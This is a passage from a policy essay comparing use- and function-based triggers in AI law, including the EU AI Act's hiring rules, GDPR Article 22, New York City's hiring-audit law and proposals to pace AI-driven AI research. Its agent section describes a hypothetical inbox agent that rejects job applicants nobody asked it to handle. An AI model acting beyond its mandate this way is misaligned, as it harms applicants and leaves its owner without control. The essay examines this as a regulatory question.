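None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or likely performance at work. Software that an employer uses to check whether past hiring decisions were consistent can qualify for the third exception if the data is anonymous. If the software also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and is high-risk.

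In hiring, this rule limits the exceptions to little more than clerical work, since almost any tool that judges candidates evaluates something about them. In its draft chapter on Annex III, the European Commission also says that providers must read the four conditions narrowly. A system that gives an official general information may count as preparatory, but one that recommends a decision in a particular case does not.

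Having a person approve the output does not exempt a system either. In the Commission's reading, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, although it may help show that the system's task is minor. Nominal involvement, such as a clerk approving each rejection, therefore can't take a ranking tool out of the high-risk category.

The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies for an exemption. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask to see those reasons. Regulators can use the database to find companies that claim an exemption, but they will have more trouble finding a company that never registers.

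The list is exhaustive, but the Commission can add, change or remove uses and amend the exceptions without a new law. It must review the list every year. New uses must fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as those already listed. The Commission could probably add software that chooses tenants for private landlords, since housing is arguably an essential service. A companion chatbot that makes a lonely teenager more isolated does not obviously fit any of the eight areas, so Parliament and the member states might have to amend the Act to cover it.

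### One hiring tool in three versions

Suppose a warehouse company receives 2,000 applications for 20 jobs. In the first version of its hiring tool, a manager writes a list of keywords and the software discards every CV that lacks them. In the second, a language model reads the CVs and ranks them, and a recruiter decides whom to interview. In the third, an AI agent, which can carry out a series of actions by itself, reads the CVs and emails the rejections without human review.

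| Version | Does the Act treat it as AI? | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter with words chosen by a manager | Probably not | No, if it is not AI |
| Keyword filter with words learned from past hiring | Yes | Yes |
| Language model that ranks applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Agent that rejects applicants | Yes | Yes |

Like the welfare formula discussed earlier, the manager's filter probably falls outside the Act's high-risk requirements because a person wrote its rules. If it rejected an experienced driver for writing "lift truck" instead of "forklift", those requirements would not protect the driver. They would apply if software had learned the keywords from old applications.

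A more elaborate set of hand-written rules might count as AI under the Act, even if the system does not learn from data. The 2026 amendments contain a list of AI technologies for organisations that assess high-risk systems, and that list includes expert systems, which typically apply rules written by people. In this respect, the list of high-risk uses depends on a definition of AI that has little to do with the harm to applicants.

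Annex III covers AI systems used to filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so software that only ranks applicants has the same legal status as software that rejects them. The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment*, a page of worked examples from the Commission, classifies a ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decisions.

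The agent has much more delegated authority than the ranking tool, but this does not put it in a stricter category. It does make the duty of human oversight harder to meet, and separate rules on automated decisions may apply. Annex III therefore classifies uses mainly by subject, such as hiring or credit, rather than by how much of the decision people delegate. This makes it harder for a company to avoid the trigger by describing a decision as advice, but it also puts a tool that only ranks applicants in the same category as one that rejects them.

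Other changes to the tool would also affect whether it is high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk exempts software that only schedules interviews or organises information from CVs into a database recruiters can search. But it treats a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria, such as years of experience, and receive a shortlist of matching people. A search box that puts the best matches at the top could arguably count as either a searchable database or a shortlisting tool.

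The model's size, training compute and accuracy do not affect the classification, so the warehouse company could replace its language model every six months without changing the legal category of its hiring tool. The classification also does not depend on whether an employer has started using the tool. Dividing the work between several programs does not avoid the high-risk classification if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants, because the Commission would assess them as one system.

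### How general-purpose models got their own chapter

The Act's own history is the strongest evidence against relying on uses alone. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI into risk levels, largely by use. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, later added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's timeline. A model that can write poems, computer code and job advertisements has no single intended purpose, so a rule based on purpose is hard to apply to it until someone builds a product with it.

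Lawmakers first tried to fit general-purpose AI into the Act's original design. In late 2021, a draft from the Council's Slovenian presidency would have left such systems outside the Act unless someone gave them a purpose that the Act covered. In December 2022, days after the release of ChatGPT, the Council proposed applying some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that companies might use for purposes on the list. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed duties for the underlying models regardless of use.

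Supporters of rules for models argued that developers make choices about training data and testing that their customers cannot inspect or correct. A flaw in one model can end up in thousands of products. If the law regulated only those products, it would put the duties on many smaller companies and not on the developer, which is best able to fix the flaw. In April 2023, the AI Now Institute, a US research group, and dozens of other experts warned that developers might escape responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.

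In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI and not the technology itself, because the risk lies in how people use it. They wanted model developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties, and worried that binding rules would hold back European companies. On this view, a model used mostly to draft emails does not become dangerous just because one customer might use it to screen job applicants.

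Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to regulate models separately, partly through the compute threshold described earlier. The three governments had a good argument about hiring, because the employer or software company that chooses the use is usually best placed to check its effects on applicants. Their argument was weaker for flaws that only the developer can correct, and for dangers such as help with making a weapon, where the person who chooses the use causes the harm.

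Lawmakers discovered from this episode, before the list had taken effect, that a list of uses could not cover everything they cared about. But the entries on the list did not fail in the same way. The 2021 proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, already covered recruitment, including the screening of applications. The final wording is similar, and it applies to a language model that ranks CVs.

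### When a customer becomes the provider

The deployer of a general-purpose system may set its purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the duties of a provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose system to software that filters applicants by their CVs. The company has not changed the model, but it becomes the provider of the hiring tool it has built. The paper is from the think tank CERRE, which received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft.

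Schnurr finds the answer less clear when a company gives all its employees a general assistant and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If such casual use were enough, many ordinary employers would become providers of high-risk AI. Universities could have the same problem if teachers used an assistant to write sample answers and then marked students' work against them.

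The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the Act as letting the user define the purpose of tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so the user may take on the provider's duties. That reading fits a tool whose maker has clearly excluded use in hiring. But if the maker has not excluded it, the Commission's draft would treat the tool as already high-risk. The rule on changing a system's purpose would not apply, so an employer who used the tool to rank applicants would normally remain a deployer rather than become a provider.

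The maker's wording therefore helps decide which company has to do the work. By excluding hiring, the maker can also avoid part of its duty to help a new provider. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, requires an original provider to give a new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. This does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

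So a small employer could become legally responsible for a model it cannot inspect, partly because of the kind of disclaimer the AI Now group had warned about. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and assistance needed. That should help a company that is openly building a hiring product, but it is less useful to one that has ignored its supplier's ban on using the model for hiring.

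A deployer can also become a provider by substantially modifying a system that is already high-risk. In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys software to screen applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to judge employees for promotion and adds analysis of video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate them. The answer is less certain if the retailer only lowers the score needed for a shortlist, or if the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version.

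### Agents with open-ended tasks

An agent can end up performing a listed use without anyone choosing it. Suppose the owner of a small business tells an office agent to "clear the inbox", which contains 300 emails, including 40 job applications. The agent compares the applicants with an old job description, invites three to an interview and rejects the rest. The agent's maker had excluded hiring from its uses, and the owner had forgotten about the vacancy.

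The agent has performed one of the functions in Annex III, but the Act classifies systems by their *intended* purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25 is not well suited to systems whose purpose "emerges from their own autonomous behaviour". The Commission's draft would treat an agent's linked actions as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, so a company could not escape the rules by dividing a hiring tool into harmless-looking steps. But the draft does not clearly explain whose intention counts when nobody asked the agent to hire.

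One solution would be to presume that the owner intended the agent to handle anything it could foreseeably find in the inbox. But anyone who gave an agent a broad task might then become a provider of high-risk AI. Another would be to hold the maker responsible for foreseeable uses, which would give the maker a reason to have the agent stop and ask before judging job applicants. A third would be to look at the agent's permissions. If the settings allow it to answer applicants without approval, the owner has delegated that authority, even if the instruction never mentioned hiring.

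The last approach would be closer to a fully function-based trigger, and a regulator could check the settings. Companies would still have to decide which permissions matter, because an agent with access to email can do many things.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several companies' systems work together. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetics and set the alarms on the ward. An improvement to the first program could make the alarms less reliable without anyone changing the alarm software. Each program may still comply when judged separately, even though the risk to patients has risen.

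The Commission is preparing guidelines on when responsibility passes from one company to another. In November 2026, members of an advisory forum on the Act discussed agents as a possible subject for the guidelines, according to Uuk's newsletter. It is too early to know whether officials will solve the problem by interpreting the test or lawmakers will have to rewrite it.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

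The high-risk rules have not applied to anyone yet. Duties for the uses listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they moved the dates because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

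The Commission had asked European standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the technical standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extension to August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on how providers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest. The standards cover how a company should comply, so the delays do not show that anyone found the list of uses unworkable.

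The Omnibus did not change Annex III or the four exceptions. It shortened the registration form for exempt systems and specified the help that an original provider must give a new one. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software used only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

A private company's hiring tool that is on the market before December 2027 will have to comply with the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. New copies of the same model can also remain exempt. Tools based on language models may lose this exemption sooner because their makers update them often, while an older, biased scoring program could stay in use for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

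The amendments also added a ban that does not rely on intended purpose alone. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may market an AI system intended to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a general image generator if it lacks adequate safeguards and its capabilities or design make such material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome. Lawmakers again found that a test based on intended purpose did not cover enough developers of general-purpose tools, but they did not limit the ban to advanced models, so it can apply even to a cheap image editor.

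The high-risk duties have not started, so regulators have not enforced them and companies have had little reason to test the limits of the definitions in court. So far, the list's durability can be judged only by its wording, which still fits well after the change from simple scoring programs to language models. Nobody knows how many providers will claim an exception they do not deserve, or how authorities will determine an agent's purpose.

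### The complaint that the list is too broad

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act for overregulating and demanding too much of high-risk systems, and thinks the Omnibus mostly gave the EU more time. The draft guidelines have added to the concern about overregulation. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), in *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act*, concludes from more than 130 pages of examples that the Commission intends to apply the rules broadly.

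Some of the examples support that reading. The Commission would treat a website that ranks self-employed people for household tasks as a recruitment system, because the ranking affects who gets work. It would do the same for software that uses people's characteristics and browsing patterns to decide who sees a job advertisement. The category would therefore include software that plumbers depend on to find customers and applicants depend on to find permanent jobs, although the two groups are in rather different positions.

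The Commission defends the list by arguing that it covers only certain uses within each area, that the exceptions remove clerical tools, and that labelling a use high-risk does not ban it. It also gives many examples of software outside the list, including tools that arrange business travel or recommend jobs to a candidate. Including targeted job advertising is also well justified, because people can't apply for a vacancy they never see and are unlikely to discover that software hid it from them.

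The critics object more convincingly to how heavy the duties are than to which uses are listed. A small company selling a simple tool for ranking job applicants faces broadly the same requirements as one selling an agent that rejects thousands of applicants a day, although some paperwork is lighter for smaller firms. Removing recruitment from the list would relieve both companies but leave applicants with less protection. The EU could keep recruitment on the list and require less of tools that leave more of the decision to people, but it would have to check how much those people actually decide.

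## Rules on automated decisions about people

The EU AI Act puts a tool that ranks job applicants in the same high-risk category as one that rejects them. Older laws on automated decisions treat the two differently because their rules depend on how much of a decision people leave to a machine. France passed the first of these laws in 1978, so they offer a much longer record of a function-based trigger than the AI Act can.

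### The same test since 1978

The French law followed a public outcry over a government plan to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. Article 2 covered decisions that involve judging a person's behaviour. Courts could not base such a decision on an automated profile at all. Government offices and companies could use a profile, but not as the only basis.

In 1995 an EU directive extended the weaker version to every member state. It gave people a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, replaced the directive in 2018. Its Article 22 covers a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant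 way.

Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) read it as a ban that applies even if nobody complains. The judgment sets out three exceptions. A company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

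In 1978, computers were mainframes that sorted records by fixed rules. By 1995 lenders were using statistical credit scores, and today a language model can read a job application and send a rejection. Legislators did not have to rewrite the test as the technology changed, because the test does not mention how the machine works. By contrast, the definition of a supercomputer in US export controls became outdated several times in one decade.

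Article 22 also doesn't depend on a definition of AI. The points formula for stopping welfare payments falls outside the AI Act, but it is still automated processing under the GDPR, so Article 22 applies if no official takes part in the decision.

The rule has lasted partly because it was rarely used. Few people relied on the 1995 provision in court, and the CJEU did not interpret Article 22 until December 2023, so the rule's long survival does not show that it works. For much of that time, the ban also covered few important decisions, because a person usually took the last step. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of hiring software in New York, identified no vendor as of 2023 whose product fully replaced human discretion. An AI agent that rejects applicants by itself would meet the old test. The trigger therefore covers more decisions as people delegate more, which is what its drafters intended.

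### The credit score that counted as a decision

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to lend to.

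If that argument had succeeded, nobody could have given her the explanation that the GDPR promises, because the lender that made the decision generally would not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, would not count as having made a decision. The CJEU saw a risk that companies could get around Article 22 by splitting a decision in two.

Article 22 applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that calculating the score was itself the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. Since nobody intervened in the calculation, the decision was solely automated, even if an employee at the bank later signed the refusal.

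As a result, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the three exceptions for its scoring, and must give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". The judgment closed a large gap without a change to the law's text. It also applied the ban to a step before the one a customer sees, and function-based triggers often fail at that earlier step.

The weak point is the word "strongly". Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions were met, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. Suppose bank A refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores, bank B refuses 60, and bank C treats the score as one of ten factors. The agency does the same calculation for all three banks, but it is probably making decisions about bank A's applicants and probably not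 about bank C's. Bank B's case could be argued either way.

A regulator can at least calculate those refusal rates from lending records, but they are imperfect evidence. People with low scores often have low incomes too, so bank A might have refused most of them anyway. Comparing applicants with similar finances and different scores would give better evidence but take more work.

It is also unclear how far the judgment applies when one organisation both produces the score and acts on it. An employer that ranks applicants with its own software holds the information needed to explain the ranking and makes the final decision, so the gap that worried the court doesn't exist. The court's broad idea of a decision might still cover the ranking, but its argument about circumvention was specific to a case with three parties.

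### When a person approves what the machine proposes

For most automated decisions, the obvious way to avoid Article 22 is to add an employee at the end of the process. European privacy regulators advised in 2018 that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Courts have found this hard to apply. In 2021, an Amsterdam court ruled against drivers whom Uber had removed from its app for suspected fraud, accepting that the company's staff had taken part in the decisions. In 2023, an appeal court ruled that the staff's contribution was not much more than symbolic.

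Human review can have little effect on automated decisions. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred.

A low rate of changes does not prove that the review was nominal, since the software might have been nearly always right. But suppose it put 5 people in every 100 in the wrong group, and clerks changed 0.6 results in every 100. Even if every change corrected a mistake, the clerks would have missed 88% of the mistakes. To judge whether a review is more than nominal, a regulator needs to know both how often the software is wrong and how often people overrule it.

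Experiments can supply that figure because the experimenter decides when the machine is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from about 82% to 46%.

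Hiring decisions show a similar effect. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 kinds of job, sometimes with simulated AI recommendations that favoured some racial groups. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them in up to about 90% of cases, yet an employer could truthfully report that a person had made every choice.

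Other research suggests that people do not defer to algorithms automatically. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, and did not find that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than a human's. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who used a risk score when deciding which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were more likely to overrule the software in those cases, although nobody had told them about the fault.

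The welfare staff had information from the call itself and from earlier records, so they could notice when a score did not fit. Participants in a hiring experiment have little except a CV and a recommendation. But the radiologists had the full image and years of training, and many still accepted a wrong answer. Information and expertise seem to help, but a job description doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will catch mistakes.

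Regulators could test reviewers directly. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to check whether screeners are paying attention. A lender could likewise insert deliberately wrong recommendations into its review queue and withdraw them before they reached a customer. If reviewers approved nearly all of them, their involvement would be nominal, regardless of the company's written procedure.

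### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial decision-making software. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it every year for differences by race and gender. The employer must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The original proposal would have covered most such tools, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, but the final law covers only those that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions.

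City officials defined that phrase to cover a tool if the employer relies only on its score or ranking, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses that output to overrule conclusions reached by other means.

Whether the second definition covers a tool can depend on how the employer describes its hiring process. Suppose software counts for 40% of a hiring decision and the interview and references count for 30% each. The software outweighs each of the other two, so the law applies. If the employer combines the interview and references into a "recruiter's assessment" worth 60%, the software no longer carries the most weight, even though nothing has changed for the applicants.

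*Null Compliance* examined how employers were responding. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for the required documents as a job seeker would. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The 391 employers came mostly from lists of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

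| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in New York City | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students found published audits for fewer than 5% of the employers. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, some may have been waiting for an auditor, and some may have emailed their notices to applicants. Others may have used the software and decided that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem the researchers call "null compliance".

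Replies from employers suggest that the last explanation matters. Of 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Two employers can buy identical software and owe applicants different protection, because the audit requirement depends on how much weight each chooses to give the output.

Employers also had a financial reason to choose the reading that exempted them from the law. Breaking it costs up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but publishing a bad audit result could lead to a much more expensive discrimination claim. The audits report impact ratios, which compare a group's selection rate with that of the group the tool selects most often. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed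 for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fail. Several also said clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private.

The city did little to check how employers interpreted the rule. It relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none when they published. Applicants could not easily complain about software they did not know an employer was using.

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible breach. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC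 Promises Improvements* that complaints were handled inconsistently and that the agency has promised to adopt most of the audit's recommendations.

State auditors found 17 possible breaches in the second audit, which suggests that an official who tries can learn something about who is covered, and that the failure is partly the city agency's fault. But the law's wording may still be a problem, because to prove a breach the agency may have to show how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

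### From "solely" to "assists"

Legislators have used many phrases for the share of a decision that a machine must have before the law applies. The differences are easiest to see in one setting. Imagine a lender that could use software in four ways:

- **Automatic:** the software refuses applications and nobody looks at them.
- **Clerk:** a clerk confirms each refusal after a few seconds.
- **Weighted:** a loan officer decides, giving the software's score 40% of the weight and income and job history 30% each.
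- **Summary:** a loan officer decides after reading the software's summary of the file.

The table applies each wording to this lender, although some of the rules listed cover other kinds of decision.

| Wording | Where it appears | Automatic | Clerk | Weighted | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solely", read literally | GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No | No | No |
| No meaningful human involvement | Britain's 2025 Act, California's privacy rules | Yes | Yes | No | No |
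| More weight than any other criterion | New York City's rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Principal basis" | US federal memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably not |
| "Substantial factor" | Colorado's repealed 2024 Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| "Facilitates" or "assists" | California's employment rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Broader wording makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by adding a clerk to the process, but it also makes coverage harder to check. An inspector can learn from computer logs whether anyone opened a file before the refusal went out. Applying a "principal basis" test requires finding out what persuaded the loan officer, who may not know. The broadest wording is easier to apply because nearly any use of the software counts, but it covers too much, as critics said of the Texas bill.

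Colorado's 2024 Act defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the term suggests, as something generated by AI that assists in making a decision and can alter the outcome. A summary that left out an applicant's pay rise could alter the outcome, so even the last arrangement might have qualified.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, jobs and health care. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that was a key factor in a human decision, but the state's privacy agency removed that provision in 2025 after businesses objected.

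California's three conditions improve on "solely" because the clerk who confirms refusals every few seconds would fail them. But they would miss some people who defer to a machine. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment could interpret the suggestions, had the images and were free to disagree, yet the least experienced still got four out of five cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Meeting the conditions shows only that a person could exercise judgement, so a regulator would need other evidence to learn whether they did.

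The state's employment rules, in force since October 2025, go much further and cover software that "facilitates" a human decision about a job. This breadth is workable because the rules' main duties are to keep records for four years and to avoid discrimination, which was already illegal. An employer therefore loses little if a tool is covered. If the rules instead banned any software that "facilitates" such a decision, recruiters couldn't use a search box. A broader trigger needs lighter duties, or ordinary office software becomes impractical to use.

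Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 and defined a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. The Act thus directly addresses nominal involvement, but it also ended the general ban on solely automated decisions, keeping strict limits only where sensitive data such as health or ethnicity is involved. Otherwise, a company may automate a decision if it informs the person and offers a human review and a way to contest the result.

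The European Commission proposed a smaller change to the GDPR in November 2025. Article 22 would state that solely automated decisions are allowed under certain conditions. The proposal, as reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". The proposal kept the word "solely", so the change concerned what companies may do once the trigger applies.

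Member states' first compromise draft then appeared to drop the proposed change to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Member states agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, but Parliament expects to settle its own only in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Until the two agree, Article 22 keeps the wording that has applied since 2018.

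### The federal rule that survived a change of president

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-21, which includes a function-based rule for US federal agencies' own use of AI. It imposes extra safeguards on "high-impact AI", defined as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, as quoted in Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does, not what it says*. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and give people a way to appeal.

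The Biden administration's March 2024 memorandum also used the phrase "principal basis". It had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, which the new version merged, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The Trump administration also kept the chief AI officers, governance boards and public lists of agencies' AI uses. It dropped some duties, including one to let people opt out in favour of a human decision where practicable.

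President Trump had revoked Biden's computing threshold for private developers in January 2025, less than three months earlier. The function-based trigger may have survived because it was better designed, but there are at least three other possible explanations.

The memorandum binds the government, not private companies, as AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025) notes, so no industry had to pay to comply with it or was lobbying against it. A 2020 law also required the budget office to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI, so an administration could rewrite the guidance but could not leave agencies without any. Trump had also signed an order on the government's use of AI in his first term, so he had helped shape this area of policy himself.

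The rule is also easy for the government to accept, because each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact and can waive the safeguards. Agencies must report waivers to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to Mondaq's *White House unveils updated AI guidelines for federal agencies*. This is more than the Pentagon discloses about its weapons reviews, but it does not reveal systems that an agency wrongly failed to classify as high-impact. New York City has had a similar problem. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes how the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

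The federal rule is also limited to systems that use machine learning or "other forms of artificial intelligence", and it excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, according to the law firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. An agency that stopped benefits with a handwritten formula could argue that the memorandum did not apply. The GDPR avoids that argument by covering all automated processing of personal data.

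Colorado is a better test of how function-based rules fare in politics, because its law binds companies. The 2024 Act required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and required annual impact assessments. Despite its function-based trigger, it drew the complaint that it would stifle innovation. Governor Jared Polis signed its repeal on 14 May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, so Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) concludes that the Act will never take effect.

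The replacement law, SB 26-189, still has a function-based trigger. It covers automated technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The technology must process personal data and produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Covered areas include jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and education (Data Privacy + Security Insider, *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect*, 2026). So a score that a loan officer weighs against other evidence can still fall under the law, though courts will have to decide how much influence is material.

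The legislature cut the duties much more deeply. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, leaving mainly disclosure and record-keeping. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* also lists human review among the remaining duties. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

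## Proposals to regulate AI that does AI research

The rules on loans, jobs and benefits mostly cover fairly ordinary software. In 2026, several people proposed function-based triggers for the most advanced models, which would apply when a model is used to build the next AI system. They worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then builds still better AI. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this had begun across the industry and might outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

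### Three proposals

The first proposal was "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July. In the passage that Willison quotes, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web counted 1,134 signatures on the first day (*1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers were not yet asking for a slowdown, so they did not need to define when one would begin.

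On 30 November, Dario Amodei set out five principles for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. After training a much stronger model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment.

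The third proposal, from Representative Greg Casar, is a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is narrower than the ban on superintelligence he co-sponsored. Reason reported in November that he had called the narrower ban a priority for the next Congress.

| Proposal | Function | What still depends on capability |
|---|---|---|
| July letter | Automated AI development | The work must be at the "frontier" |
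| Amodei's legal wait | Using a model to improve future models | The model must be much stronger, and the company near the frontier |
| Anthropic's own wait | Research meant to make future models more capable, but not safety or security work | The model must advance the frontier |
| Casar's ban | AI building AI | The new AI must be better |

The main weakness in Amodei's trigger is the phrase "much stronger." If regulators compared each model with the one before it, a company could release eight models in a row, each 10% better than the last, without ever having to wait, although the eighth would be more than twice as good as the model the series started from. Anthropic's verdicts on biological weapons have the same problem. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but after a few years every new model would be much stronger than the baseline. That might be acceptable here, because the rule would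 then require every new model from a leading company to wait.

On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called instead for evolving limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Their trigger is based entirely on sophistication, and it has the same comparison problems as the AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

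### How three companies define automated research

Three AI companies already have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework and the test Anthropic applied in 2026.

| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI dramatically accelerates research, which the company judges against a doubling of the pace |
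| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration: people have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

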